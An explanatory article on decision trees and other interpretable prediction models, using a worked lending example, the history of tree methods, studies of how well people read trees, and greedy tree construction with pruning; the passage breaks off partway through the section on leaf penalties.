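# Intrinsically interpretable models: decision trees, and whether transparency makes a model reliable and fair

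## Decision trees, black boxes and a small worked example

A prediction model is a rule that takes known facts about a case and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a patient will survive the month or a borrower will repay. Most such models now come from machine learning, in which a computer program derives the rule from past cases with known outcomes. Some of these rules contain millions of numbers and nobody can follow them, while others are short enough to read in full and apply by hand. Researchers call the readable ones intrinsically interpretable models, because a person can follow how they reach their outputs without a second method to explain them afterwards. The standard example is the decision tree, a branching series of questions with a prediction at the end of every branch.

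Interpretable models have their strongest advocates in high-stakes decisions, where a mistake can seriously harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, blames a lack of transparency and accountability for several such harms: mistaken denials of parole, poor bail decisions that led to the release of dangerous criminals, and pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. Rudin's remedy is to use models that are transparent from the start, meaning that a person can read and follow how they work.

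### A lender and 1,000 past applicants

Suppose a lender holds records on 1,000 past applicants. It lent to all of them, so it knows that 710 repaid and 290 did not. Lending is one of the fields in which people use these models in practice. Each record holds information about the applicant, such as income, missed payments and time in the present job. An item that a model uses as input is called a feature. The 1,000 records are the training data, from which a program has built a tree with three questions.

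The first question, at the root of the tree, is whether the applicant's income is above a fixed threshold. If it is, the lender approves the loan without asking anything else. If not, the second question is whether the applicant has ever missed a payment. If they have, the lender refuses the loan. If they haven't, the third question is whether they have been in their job for at least two years. The lender approves the loan if they have and refuses it otherwise. Each answer is a branch. An end point, where the tree gives a prediction, is a leaf, and the series of answers that leads to a leaf is a path.

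| Path | Past applicants | Repaid | Decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 500 | 450 (90%) | Approve | 50 |
| Lower income, a missed payment | 200 | 60 (30%) | Refuse | 60 |
| Lower income, no missed payment, two years or more in the job | 180 | 150 (83%) | Approve | 30 |
| Lower income, no missed payment, less than two years in the job | 120 | 50 (42%) | Refuse | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 710 (71%) | | 190 |

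A leaf holds a prediction ("will repay" or "will not"), which the lender turns into a decision. The prediction is the majority outcome among past applicants at that leaf, so the applicants in the minority are the errors. There are 190 errors and 810 correct predictions, an accuracy of 81%. A lender who approved everybody would have been right 710 times, or 71%, so using the three questions reduces the errors from 290 to 190.

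The 190 errors are of two kinds, which accuracy counts equally. In 80 cases the tree would approve someone who did not repay, and in the other 110 it would refuse someone who did. The lender loses money on the bad loans, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. Modellers can give the two kinds of error different weights, and in medicine they often do. In a well-known tree for heart-attack patients, discussed again below, Leo Breiman and three fellow statisticians weighted the errors 8 to 3, treating it as worse to class a patient in danger as safe than to make the opposite mistake.

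Suppose a new applicant, Rosa, has a lower income, has never missed a payment and started her job fourteen months ago. She goes through all three questions and is refused. Her leaf contains 120 earlier applicants, 50 of whom repaid. Anyone with the tree can check this in a few seconds, and can also see that the same application ten months later would reach the neighbouring leaf and be approved. An applicant with a higher income and several missed payments is approved at the first question, because that path doesn't include the question about missed payments. This is normal in trees. Quinlan (1986) points out in *Induction of Decision Trees* that a path may involve only some of the features. In the paper's small example, which classifies Saturday mornings by whether the weather suits some activity, an overcast sky is enough to decide the answer.

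Rosa is not among the 1,000, so the figure of 81% does not strictly apply to her. It measures how well the tree fits the cases used to build it. A lender needs to know how accurate the tree is on new cases, and the usual way to estimate this is to leave some records out when building the model, then test the finished model on them. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes a 1970s project that did this. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which its molecules break. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure and divided them at random into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. A decision tree that drew on a set of 1,500 yes–no questions reached 95% accuracy, both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. Testing on a random sample assumes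 that future cases will resemble past ones, which may not hold if a lender's next applicants come from another town or apply in a recession.

### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow, the opposite of a readable model. Rudin gives two reasons a model may be one. It may be too complicated for any human to understand, like a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, each working on the results of the last. Or it may be proprietary, meaning its owner keeps it secret, like the model behind the COMPAS risk score used in American criminal courts.

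The loan tree could easily become either kind of black box. Suppose the lender replaces it with a hundred trees, builds each with some randomness so that they differ, and lets the majority decide. This is a random forest, a method Breiman developed because it predicts better than a single tree. Each tree may be readable, but Rosa's refusal now results from a hundred paths and a vote, and Breiman thought untangling such a vote was "a Herculean task". Alternatively, suppose the lender keeps its three questions but refuses to show them to anyone. Rosa is then no better off than with the forest, although any loan officer could explain the rule to her in half a minute.

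The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the secret tree would make it understandable at once, but publishing the forest would give Rosa little she could use. A simple model helps her only if she, or somebody acting for her, is allowed to see it. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models secret. Rudin observes that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple, open model did the same job.

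### How trees became the standard example

Decision trees are readable partly because of the limits of early computing. De Ville (2013), in *Decision trees*, traces the modern versions to Belson, who analysed national audience surveys for the BBC in the 1950s with punch cards and mechanical calculators. The method suited these machines because it needed only sorting and counting. Belson sorted the respondents by one characteristic, looked for subgroups whose answers differed from what was expected, and then repeated the process within each subgroup. A person can carry out this simple procedure and understand the resulting tree unaided.

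*Problems in the Analysis of Survey Data, and a Proposal* (Morgan and Sonquist, 1963) contains the first published algorithm for growing trees of this family. Morgan and Sonquist were concerned with interaction effects, where the influence of one factor depends on another, rather than readability as such. Standard regression adds up a separate contribution from each factor, and the analyst has to specify any interactions in advance, whereas a tree finds them as it grows. De Ville illustrates this with 1,309 passengers of the *Titanic*. The tree splits first by sex (73% of the women and girls survived, against 19% of the men and boys) and then by age, which works in opposite directions for the two sexes. Females over about 31 survived more often than younger ones (83% against 68%), while males aged about ten or more survived far less often than small boys (17% against 58%). A reader can see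 this pattern at a glance in the tree, but a formula that added a fixed amount for age would have missed it.

In one of Morgan and Sonquist's own trials, a tree with 21 groups accounted for two-thirds of the variation in the outcome, while a regression with 30 terms accounted for 36%. Statisticians had reasons for being slow to take an interest. According to Loh's *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (2014), Einhorn showed by simulation in 1972 that the program could severely overfit, fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases. This makes it hard to take a figure like two-thirds at face value. A year later, Doyle pointed out that when two features carry much the same information, only one of them may appear in the tree. If savings rise and fall with income among the lender's applicants, a tree that includes only income does not show this, and readers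 may conclude that savings do not matter.

Interest revived with *Classification and Regression Trees*, the book that Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. Its best-known example is a tree for heart-attack patients. According to the American Mathematical Society's introductory article *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, a hospital in San Diego recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart-attack patients in the late 1970s, with the aim of identifying new patients at risk of dying within 30 days. The tree used only three of these variables, which were the lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, the patient's age, and the presence of sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat. TIBCO's software documentation page *Characteristics of Classification Trees* gives one path through the tree, which predicts death for a patient who has a pressure above 91,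 is over 62.5 years old and has sinus tachycardia. The American Mathematical Society reports that this short test was more accurate than any other then known. The example probably spread because the tree was simple enough for a nurse to memorise. However, the tree was built from the records of 215 people at one medical centre, so its use elsewhere depended on their being typical of heart-attack patients in general.

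Computer scientists came to trees by a different route. In the early 1980s the leading practical form of artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program that followed rules specialists had dictated to an engineer. Quinlan writes that interviews yielded a few rules per working day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. Quinlan's program ID3, which began as an answer to a challenge about a chess endgame, instead derived the rules from examples and wrote them out as a tree. The knowledge stayed explicit, as it had been in the dictated rules. Trees entered machine learning through ID3 and its successor C4.5, and statistics through the 1984 book.

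Doctors, meanwhile, had been using decision trees that were not produced by a learning algorithm. Armstrong, in *From Clues to Algorithms in Clinical Reasoning*, argues that until the mid-twentieth century clinicians reasoned like detectives, assembling clues using judgement learned through apprenticeship. Then studies found wide variation and frequent error in what clinicians observed, and medicine turned to numerical indexes, flow charts, decision trees and protocols built on "if–then" logic. A tree learned from data therefore looked familiar to clinicians. *The use of classification and regression trees* (2001), a rather sceptical paper on clinical epidemiology, attributes the method's appeal partly to its apparent simplicity and partly to its seeming closer to the way clinicians make decisions.

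Decision trees had a firm reputation for being easy to interpret by 2001, when Breiman gave them an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman supported the trees' A+ with an anecdote. In the late 1970s, Breiman had studied delays in criminal trials and showed a large tree to an assembly of Colorado judges. One of its splits separated out District N, where cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on the way out heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judges had clearly read the tree, but the split showed only that cases in District N took longer. The judge added the explanation that people there were dragging their feet.

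### From readable to reliable and fair

Trees are still valued for their transparency. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026) open *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, a highly mathematical paper, by contrasting trees with black boxes such as neural networks, and call the transparency of trees particularly critical in health care, criminal justice and credit scoring. People who recommend transparent models usually claim other benefits too. *Intrinsically Interpretable Models*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, groups its examples under transparency and reliability. Under transparency, it describes a hiring tool whose written criteria employers can explain to applicants and review for fairness. Under reliability, it describes a fraud-detection model whose parts people can understand and validate, "ensuring reliable performance".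 The guide also warns that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree, and that this affects reliability.

The history suggests how transparency came to be associated with reliability and fairness. Medicine adopted explicit rules because unexplained judgement had proved erratic, so writing the rule down and making it dependable were parts of one reform. Quinlan preferred the simpler of two trees that fitted the training data equally well, because it was more likely to have captured a real pattern and would do better on unseen cases. Rudin argues that bias is much easier to detect and debate in a model that people can read. Of these three arguments, only Rudin's depends on people reading the model. Quinlan's is about the tree's size and would apply equally to a small tree that nobody could see.

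Reliability here means performing as intended in use, including on cases that differ from the training data. Fairness may concern how a decision is made or how its benefits and errors are distributed among groups. Rosa can understand the lender's three questions, but she cannot learn from them whether the tree will do as well next year as it did on the 1,000, or whether the 110 good payers it would have refused came mostly from one part of town. Why, then, do so many people treat readability as a form of reliability and fairness, and are they right?

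## What makes a model interpretable without extra aids

Whether readable models are more reliable or fairer depends partly on what counts as readable, and researchers disagree about that. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. Some researchers meant that a person could understand how the model works, while others meant only that somebody could give a useful account of its predictions afterwards. Lipton calls the first of these transparency, and distinguishes transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of the procedure that trains it.

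### Lipton's three notions

Simulatability, in the strict sense, means that a person can take in the whole model at once. Under Lipton's test, someone who has the input data and the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The lender's tree passes easily. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but expects the limits of human thinking to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude, which could still be as wide as the range from a minute to a week.

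Simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the length of a single calculation. In trees, the two can differ greatly. The lender's tree has only three questions, and Rosa had to answer all of them, but in a larger tree most questions lie off any given path. If every path has d yes–no questions, the tree has 2^d leaves, so ten questions per path gives 1,024 leaves. A person could work through any single prediction from a tree that is much too big to read in full.

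A model is decomposable if each of its parts, meaning every input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs must make sense individually, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Lipton also warns against trusting parts because they look intuitive. In a formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who took that weight for the effect of the vaccine could be wrong about whether the vaccine raises or lowers risk.

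Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and one can prove that its training will reach a unique solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Trees fall somewhere between the two, because a person can follow each step of the usual tree-building procedure, as Belson did with punch cards, but the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best tree.

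### A definition that depends on the domain

Rudin thinks interpretability can have no all-purpose definition because it differs from one field to another. Usually, an interpretable model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the domain. For instance, a lender might require that the predicted chance of repayment never fall as income rises, if nothing else changes. Constraints can also come from physical laws. For tabular data with meaningful features, Rudin often finds sparsity, or how small the model is, a useful measure, reasoning that people can handle only about five to nine things at once.

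Rudin's spectrum runs from fully transparent models, where a reader understands how all the variables work together, to models with a single light constraint, such as the rule about income. A large neural network that satisfied that rule would fall on this spectrum but completely fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

The definition is weak because it relies on the phrase "useful to someone", and almost any model is useful to its owner. The phrase is meaningful only once the modeller names the person and the purpose. Lipton similarly argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which meaning they have in mind and show that the model meets it.

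### Four hard cases

The definitions give the same result for the lender's tree, so it is a poor test of them. The table also applies simulatability and decomposability to four harder cases.

| Model | Can a person follow the whole model? | Can a person follow one prediction? | Do the parts have a plain meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's tree, 4 leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A balanced tree with 10,000 leaves | No | Yes, 13 or 14 questions | Yes |
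| A small tree on unnamed features | Yes | Yes | No |
| A forest of 500 trees with 4 leaves each | No | No, up to 1,500 questions | Yes |
| A short formula kept secret | Insiders only | Insiders only | Insiders only |

Whether a tree of 10,000 leaves is interpretable depends on who is asking. Rosa could still check her own refusal in a minute or two, because she needs to follow only one path. A regulator who suspects that the lender treats some part of town unfairly needs all the paths, and nobody could read all 9,999 questions and say what kinds of applicant the lender turns away.

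Some small trees use features that have no names. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that had learned to play video games, including Ms. Pac-Man. One network condenses the screen into 16 numbers, and the trees use those numbers to predict the game-playing network's moves. In one worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, feature 7 (0.00) is not above 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is not above 20.08. Anyone can follow these three steps, but they don't show whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost.

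Qian and colleagues showed 50 people game states together with a tree of this kind, asked them to work out its moves, and concluded that their method preserved comprehensibility and trust. However, a correct answer requires only comparing two numbers. The researchers also had a large language model explain the trees in ordinary English, which a self-explanatory model should not need. They recognise the problem and plan to give each feature a meaning in future work. They also point out that people can read the models directly in another game, where the features are quantities such as speed and angle.

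Engineered features cause the same trouble in more serious settings. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) used a tree to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to labour market programmes. Before the tree was built, the features were altered to remove their connection with attributes that the decision maker regards as sensitive. The tree was as small as any other, but its thresholds were hard to interpret because they applied to the altered values. The researchers therefore added a step that translates the thresholds back into the original features. If Rosa's lender altered its features in a similar way and told her that her adjusted income was below 0.4, she would need that translation too.

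The forest has 2,000 leaves in total, a fifth as many as the large tree, and each of its trees is as easy to read as the lender's. But a single prediction can take up to 1,500 answers and a count of 500 votes, while the large tree needs at most 14 answers. The forest does well on decomposability, which suggests that meaningful parts are not enough to make a model interpretable when there are so many of them.

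A formula could satisfy every one of Lipton's notions and still be a black box to Rosa if its owner keeps it secret. Lipton's test assumes the person has the parameters, so unlike Rudin's definition of a black box, it doesn't address access.

### Are trees interpretable as a class?

Lipton concludes that decision trees, linear models, and rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable. A sufficiently deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so not all trees are interpretable.

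Defenders can accept this without weakening their position much, because they usually recommend small trees built on features that people understand. Rudin's definition already fits this view, since it makes a model's interpretability depend on a constraint, and a tree with no size limit lacks that constraint. Defenders can also reply that limiting size helps people understand trees more than it helps them understand networks. A tree cut down to five leaves gives five readable rules, whereas the intermediate values in a small network may still mean nothing to anybody.

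*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers some evidence for this reply. In its experiment, people used a tree, a decision list (rules to try in order) and a simplified neural network as decision aids. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher for usability and interpretability, and completed five prompts faster with them. When the researchers later showed them the full network, participants consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had been given that instead. A neural network could still be easier to understand than a tree, as Lipton argues, but probably only if the tree is very large or the network is tiny.

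### The same rule in other forms

Trees are one of several kinds of readable model, and these kinds can be similar. The lender's rule, for example, can easily be written as a rule list, a series of if–then rules in which the first one that applies decides the case: approve if the income is above the threshold; otherwise refuse if there is a missed payment; otherwise approve if the applicant has two years in the job; otherwise refuse.

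The model can also be a point score. Applicants get 2 points for the higher income, 1 for never having missed a payment and 1 for two years in the job, and anyone with at least 2 points is approved. Every applicant gets the same decision as before. Rosa scores 1, for her payment record, and is refused.

Each form makes different things easy to see. A tree or a list lets the reader stop early, so an applicant with the higher income needs only one question. A point score requires the whole sum, but it shows at once that Rosa is one point short. Scores have a long history in lending. Lipton mentions that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Rule lists have attracted attention in criminal justice, where Rudin offers a list of three rules, based on age and the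 number of past crimes, as an alternative to COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors.

Like point scores, additive models add up one contribution per feature, but they are more flexible because each contribution can follow a curve, which the reader looks up on a graph. In the basic version, the curve for one feature cannot depend on another feature, so the model would miss the pattern that a tree finds among the *Titanic*'s passengers. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces additive models whose curves can change with conditions on other features. In a test, 25 people ranging from novices to experts each answered five warm-up questions, and 83.2% of the answers were correct. The questions in the study were about how much a feature contributed to a prediction and how the prediction would change if that feature changed.

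None of these forms guarantees that a model will be easy to read. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, describe a formula for predicting loan default that multiplies 42 features together, each raised to its own power. Few people could take it in, even though nothing in it is hidden. The researchers simplified such formulas in steps, first dropping the features with the smallest powers, then ignoring the sizes of the powers and keeping only whether each feature raises or lowers the risk. They also turned formulas into scores and into tallies, which simply count warning signs.

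Their small illustration predicts credit-card default from three such signs: high use of available credit, short employment and low age. The score gives these 5, 3 and 1 points and flags anyone with 6 or more, while the tally flags anyone with at least two signs. Both methods flag an older applicant with high credit use and short employment, who has 8 points and two signs. Only the tally flags an applicant whose two signs are low age and short employment, because these add up to only 4 points.

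Across four financial data sets, dropping features barely reduced predictive performance. Finance professionals and AI researchers who assessed the simplified versions found them more readable, but their preferred version varied with their professional background.

### How well people follow trees

Decision trees were considered readable before most experiments tested this, and one of the best-known experiments favoured decision tables, which set out the combinations of conditions in a grid. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared trees, tables and written rules. The participants were business students with no experience of any of these formats. They classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more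 accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and afterwards voted them the easiest to use.

A table and a tree can express the same rule. If people do better with the table, readability depends partly on layout, and a lender could improve it without changing any decisions. The result may not hold everywhere, since an earlier study by Subramanian and colleagues found that users preferred trees to tables in games.

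In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues studied only trees. They wrote 98 questions about 11 trees with 3 to 11 leaves each. Most of the trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects. Sixty-nine people took part and 52 finished.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
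| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Say which features must change for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that do not fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Most people can evidently follow a path through a small tree, but they find it harder to say what would have to change, which is what Rosa would most like to know. The general public would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because the respondents were data-mining experts, other IT specialists and informatics students who had taken at least an introductory course in data mining. On the hardest task the experts got 89% right and the students 64%. At 17.8 seconds a tree, working through a forest of 500 trees for one applicant would take about two and a half hours.

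Piltaver and colleagues also found support for separating the length of a calculation from the size of a model. In the classification task, a longer path to the relevant leaf significantly increased the time people needed in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had a weaker effect in this task, but when people rated whole trees, it best predicted how difficult they found them. Its correlation with difficulty was 0.97 across the 11 trees, compared with 0.57 for the tree's depth, meaning the length of its longest path.

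Respondents valued meaningful names nearly as much as small size. On a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a tree with meaningful names to one with meaningless names by an average of 1.54, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. They preferred a drawn tree to a plain-text version even more strongly, by 2.31. These are opinions about ease, not measurements of it, but they suggest that a modeller who counts only leaves will overlook much of what makes a tree interpretable.

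*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the kind of complexity more systematically. It tested decision sets, which are collections of if–then rules, about the meals and medicines that suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The study recruited 900 people online and kept 367; most of the others were excluded for failing the practice questions. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one was correct, or said whether a change in the facts would change that answer.

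Newly defined concepts slowed people down the most, by something like 20 seconds overall, compared with about 10 for longer rules and at most a few for repeated terms. People were faster when the rule spelled out the conditions instead of using a defined term, by about 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 in the meals version. If the lender defined a "stable applicant" as someone with a clean record and two years in the job, rules using that term might look tidier but take longer to follow.

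None of these variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy first, so difficulty showed up as extra time. After the exclusions, the results also describe only people who had already shown they could do the task. A busy loan officer might work faster and make more mistakes.

How interpretable a model is also depends on the reader. In an experiment with 231 online participants, reported in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people predicted a computer agent's actions better from a tree than from a text description. But those with little experience of computing did significantly better with text, and Rosa may well belong to this group.

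People do not always prefer the smallest model. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which users found larger models more comprehensible on one data set and smaller ones on another. In earlier work by Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts could presumably follow the short rules, but they seem to have doubted that so few facts could justify a diagnosis, and simulatability does not address that doubt.

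### Explanations added afterwards

Instead of using a readable model, a lender can keep a black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Lipton describes several kinds. A second model may write a sentence justifying the prediction, or a simple formula may imitate the black box for cases close to the one being explained. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Other methods show similar past cases. If the lender used a forest, it might tell Rosa that her short time in the job had counted most against her.

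Rudin's objection applies to explanations that are themselves models, built to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. If such an explanation always matched the black box, the lender could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. If it does not always match, it is wrong about some cases. In Rudin's example, an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, so a tenth of the explanations are incorrect. For the lender, that would be 100 of its 1,000 applicants. Rudin argues that people cannot trust such explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

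The lender can run both models on Rosa's application to check whether hers is one of the 100 cases where they disagree, but it cannot so easily tell whether two models that agree do so for the same reason. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has used, so an explanation that predicted arrest from race could match the model quite well while naming a feature the model never uses. She believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Even with 90% agreement, then, well over a tenth of the explanations could be faulty. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), a comparison of methods for summarising forests, accordingly measures both how far each method's predictions differ from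 the forest's and how far the variables it relies on differ from the forest's.

How often a simple model agrees with the network it imitates can be a poor guide even to its behaviour. Qian and colleagues built two simple imitations of a neural network that played a spacecraft-landing game. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78% of situations and a logistic regression in 73%, but the tree achieved only 46% of the network's score and the regression 198%. A few disagreements at critical moments can evidently matter more than many at other times.

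Rudin also objects that some explanations leave out too much to be useful. The saliency map for why a photograph shows a Siberian husky can look almost the same as the map for why it shows a flute. She adds that an explanation gives users a second model to troubleshoot and may not help them add their own knowledge. For example, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this, although they would see it immediately in a transparent model. She would prefer to call most of these explanations summaries of predictions, or trends.

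Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that an explanation can be informative without copying the model. Lipton observes that doctors often support a treatment by citing similar cases, which is informative even though it doesn't reveal how they reached the decision. Humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and they may explain their decisions through quite different processes from those they used to decide, yet people still ask them for reasons. A local explanation also only needs to be right about applicants like Rosa, since its errors about very different applicants do not affect her.

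They can also question Rudin's last step. The forest may predict well even if an explanation of it is unreliable, and the lender can test its predictions on new cases. Lipton similarly notes that if trust only means confidence in a model's performance, a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy. He worries that doctors' preference for transparent models could hold back better health care, and may in some cases only reflect an institutional bias against new methods.

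These replies defend some explanations as useful, but a useful explanation can still be false. Lipton himself warns that a method designed to satisfy people may learn to produce plausible but misleading accounts, much as admissions officers have used words like "leadership" and "originality" to disguise discrimination. For a lender with a table of familiar features, Rudin's case is also stronger than the argument about 90% agreement suggests, because a simple model can be worth using even if it doesn't imitate the complicated one. When Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified their formulas, agreement with the originals sometimes fell faster than predictive performance. Their originals were not black boxes, but a short rule might likewise explain a forest badly and still predict repayment about as well as the forest does.

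## How decision trees are learned and kept small enough to read

To build the lender's tree, a program had to choose which features to test, in what order, and when to stop. It could easily have continued until the tree had hundreds of leaves. Most such programs are greedy, meaning they add one test at a time, choosing whichever is best at that point, and never revise an earlier choice.

### Choosing one question at a time

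A greedy program needs a measure of how good a question is. CART, the method in the 1984 book by Breiman and three colleagues, uses Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group repaid, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is the chance that two random draws from the group give different outcomes, if the first applicant is put back before the second draw. Impurity is 0 when everybody or nobody repaid, and peaks at 0.5 when exactly half did.

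Among all 1,000 applicants, 71% repaid, so the impurity at the root is 2 × 0.71 × 0.29, or 0.412. The income question divides them into 500 with higher incomes, of whom 90% repaid (impurity 0.180), and 500 with lower incomes, of whom 52% repaid (0.499). The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.340. The program calculates this average for every feature, and for every possible threshold of each numeric feature, then keeps the question with the lowest result. It then repeats the search within each group. For the 500 lower-income applicants, two of the candidate questions compare as follows.

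| Question | Groups | Average impurity | Fall from 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever missed a payment? | 200 (60 repaid) and 300 (200 repaid) | 0.435 | 0.065 |
| Two years or more in the job? | 280 (185 repaid) and 220 (75 repaid) | 0.449 | 0.050 |

The missed-payment question lowers impurity more, so it comes first. The job question comes next for the 300 applicants who have never missed a payment, and lowers their impurity from 0.444 to 0.361.

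Choosing questions by how many errors they remove would give the income question no value, even though it allows two later questions to remove 100 errors between them. Most people in both income groups repaid, so with only the income question the lender would still approve everybody and make 290 errors. Gini impurity avoids this problem because its graph curves everywhere, so any question that separates groups with different repayment rates lowers the average impurity. The graph of the error rate is two straight lines that meet at p = 0.5, so the average error rate stays the same when both groups fall on the same line.

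Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared greedy trees on 109 real data sets. Those that used Gini impurity or another curved measure were significantly more accurate on new cases than those that counted errors. Quinlan's ID3 and C4.5 use a curved measure, entropy, which is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The procedure is also fast. The program sorts the applicants by each numerical feature, then runs through each sorted list once, updating its counts at each possible threshold. Building a tree therefore takes about as long as sorting the data.

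### Stopping and pruning

Without limits, a greedy program keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single outcome or no remaining question separates the applicants. Many leaves would then hold two or three people and reflect accidents of the training data. Modellers can prevent this by setting a maximum depth or a minimum number of applicants per leaf.

Such limits still allow questions that don't help the lender. Suppose the program uses the job question to split the 200 lower-income applicants who have missed a payment. Of the 100 with two years in the job, 35 repaid, and of the other 100, 25 did. Impurity falls slightly, from 0.420 to 0.415, so the question counts as an improvement. But the lender would refuse both groups anyway, so the question adds a leaf to the tree without changing any decisions.

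Pruning removes questions like this after the tree has grown. CART adds a fixed penalty for every leaf and cuts off any branch that reduces errors by less than the penalty its leaves add. Modellers usually set the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, build a tree on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each part. Pruning a grown tree is safer than stopping at the first question that removes no errors, a rule that would have stopped the lender's tree at the root.

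However, pruning cannot replace a poor question near the root with a better one. In *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out that even the best pruned version of a greedy tree keeps the original tree's faults. They add that users of greedy methods cannot tell how far their tree is from the best one.

### Why greedy trees can be too large

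Suppose another lender offers weekly or monthly instalments, and borrowers repay only when the instalments match how often they receive their wages. Half the borrowers get weekly wages and half monthly, and each group is divided equally between the two plans. A tree with four leaves could predict every case correctly by splitting on both wage frequency and instalment frequency. Splitting on either one alone doesn't help, because half the borrowers in each branch repay and impurity stays at 0.5. A greedy program will therefore choose any other feature that happens to correlate slightly with repayment, and may then have to repeat the two useful splits in several branches.

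Garey and Graham showed in 1974 that a greedy tree can be arbitrarily many times larger than the best tree. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for accuracy in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*. For any depth limit, there are datasets on which a greedy tree does little better than random guessing, while another tree within the limit classifies nearly every case correctly.

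These are worst cases, and greedy trees are less oversized on ordinary data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and others, shows two trees for Monk 2, a classic test problem. CART's tree has 16 leaves, while the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size has 9. In 1995, Murthy and Salzberg ran simulations in which they knew the true tree. The greedy tree's average path was close to the shortest possible, but its longest path was about twice as long as necessary. The extra size would therefore matter less to Rosa than to a regulator who has to read every path.

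### A price for every leaf

Instead of building a tree step by step, one can define what counts as a good tree and search for the best one. The usual score is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, plus a penalty λ (lambda) for each leaf:

score = errors / n + λ × number of leaves

Here n is the number of training cases, and a lower score is better. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it removes more than one error per hundred training cases, or more than 10 errors in the lender's data.

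| Tree | Errors | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four leaves | 190 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Three leaves, without the job question | 210 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| One leaf, approve everybody | 290 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

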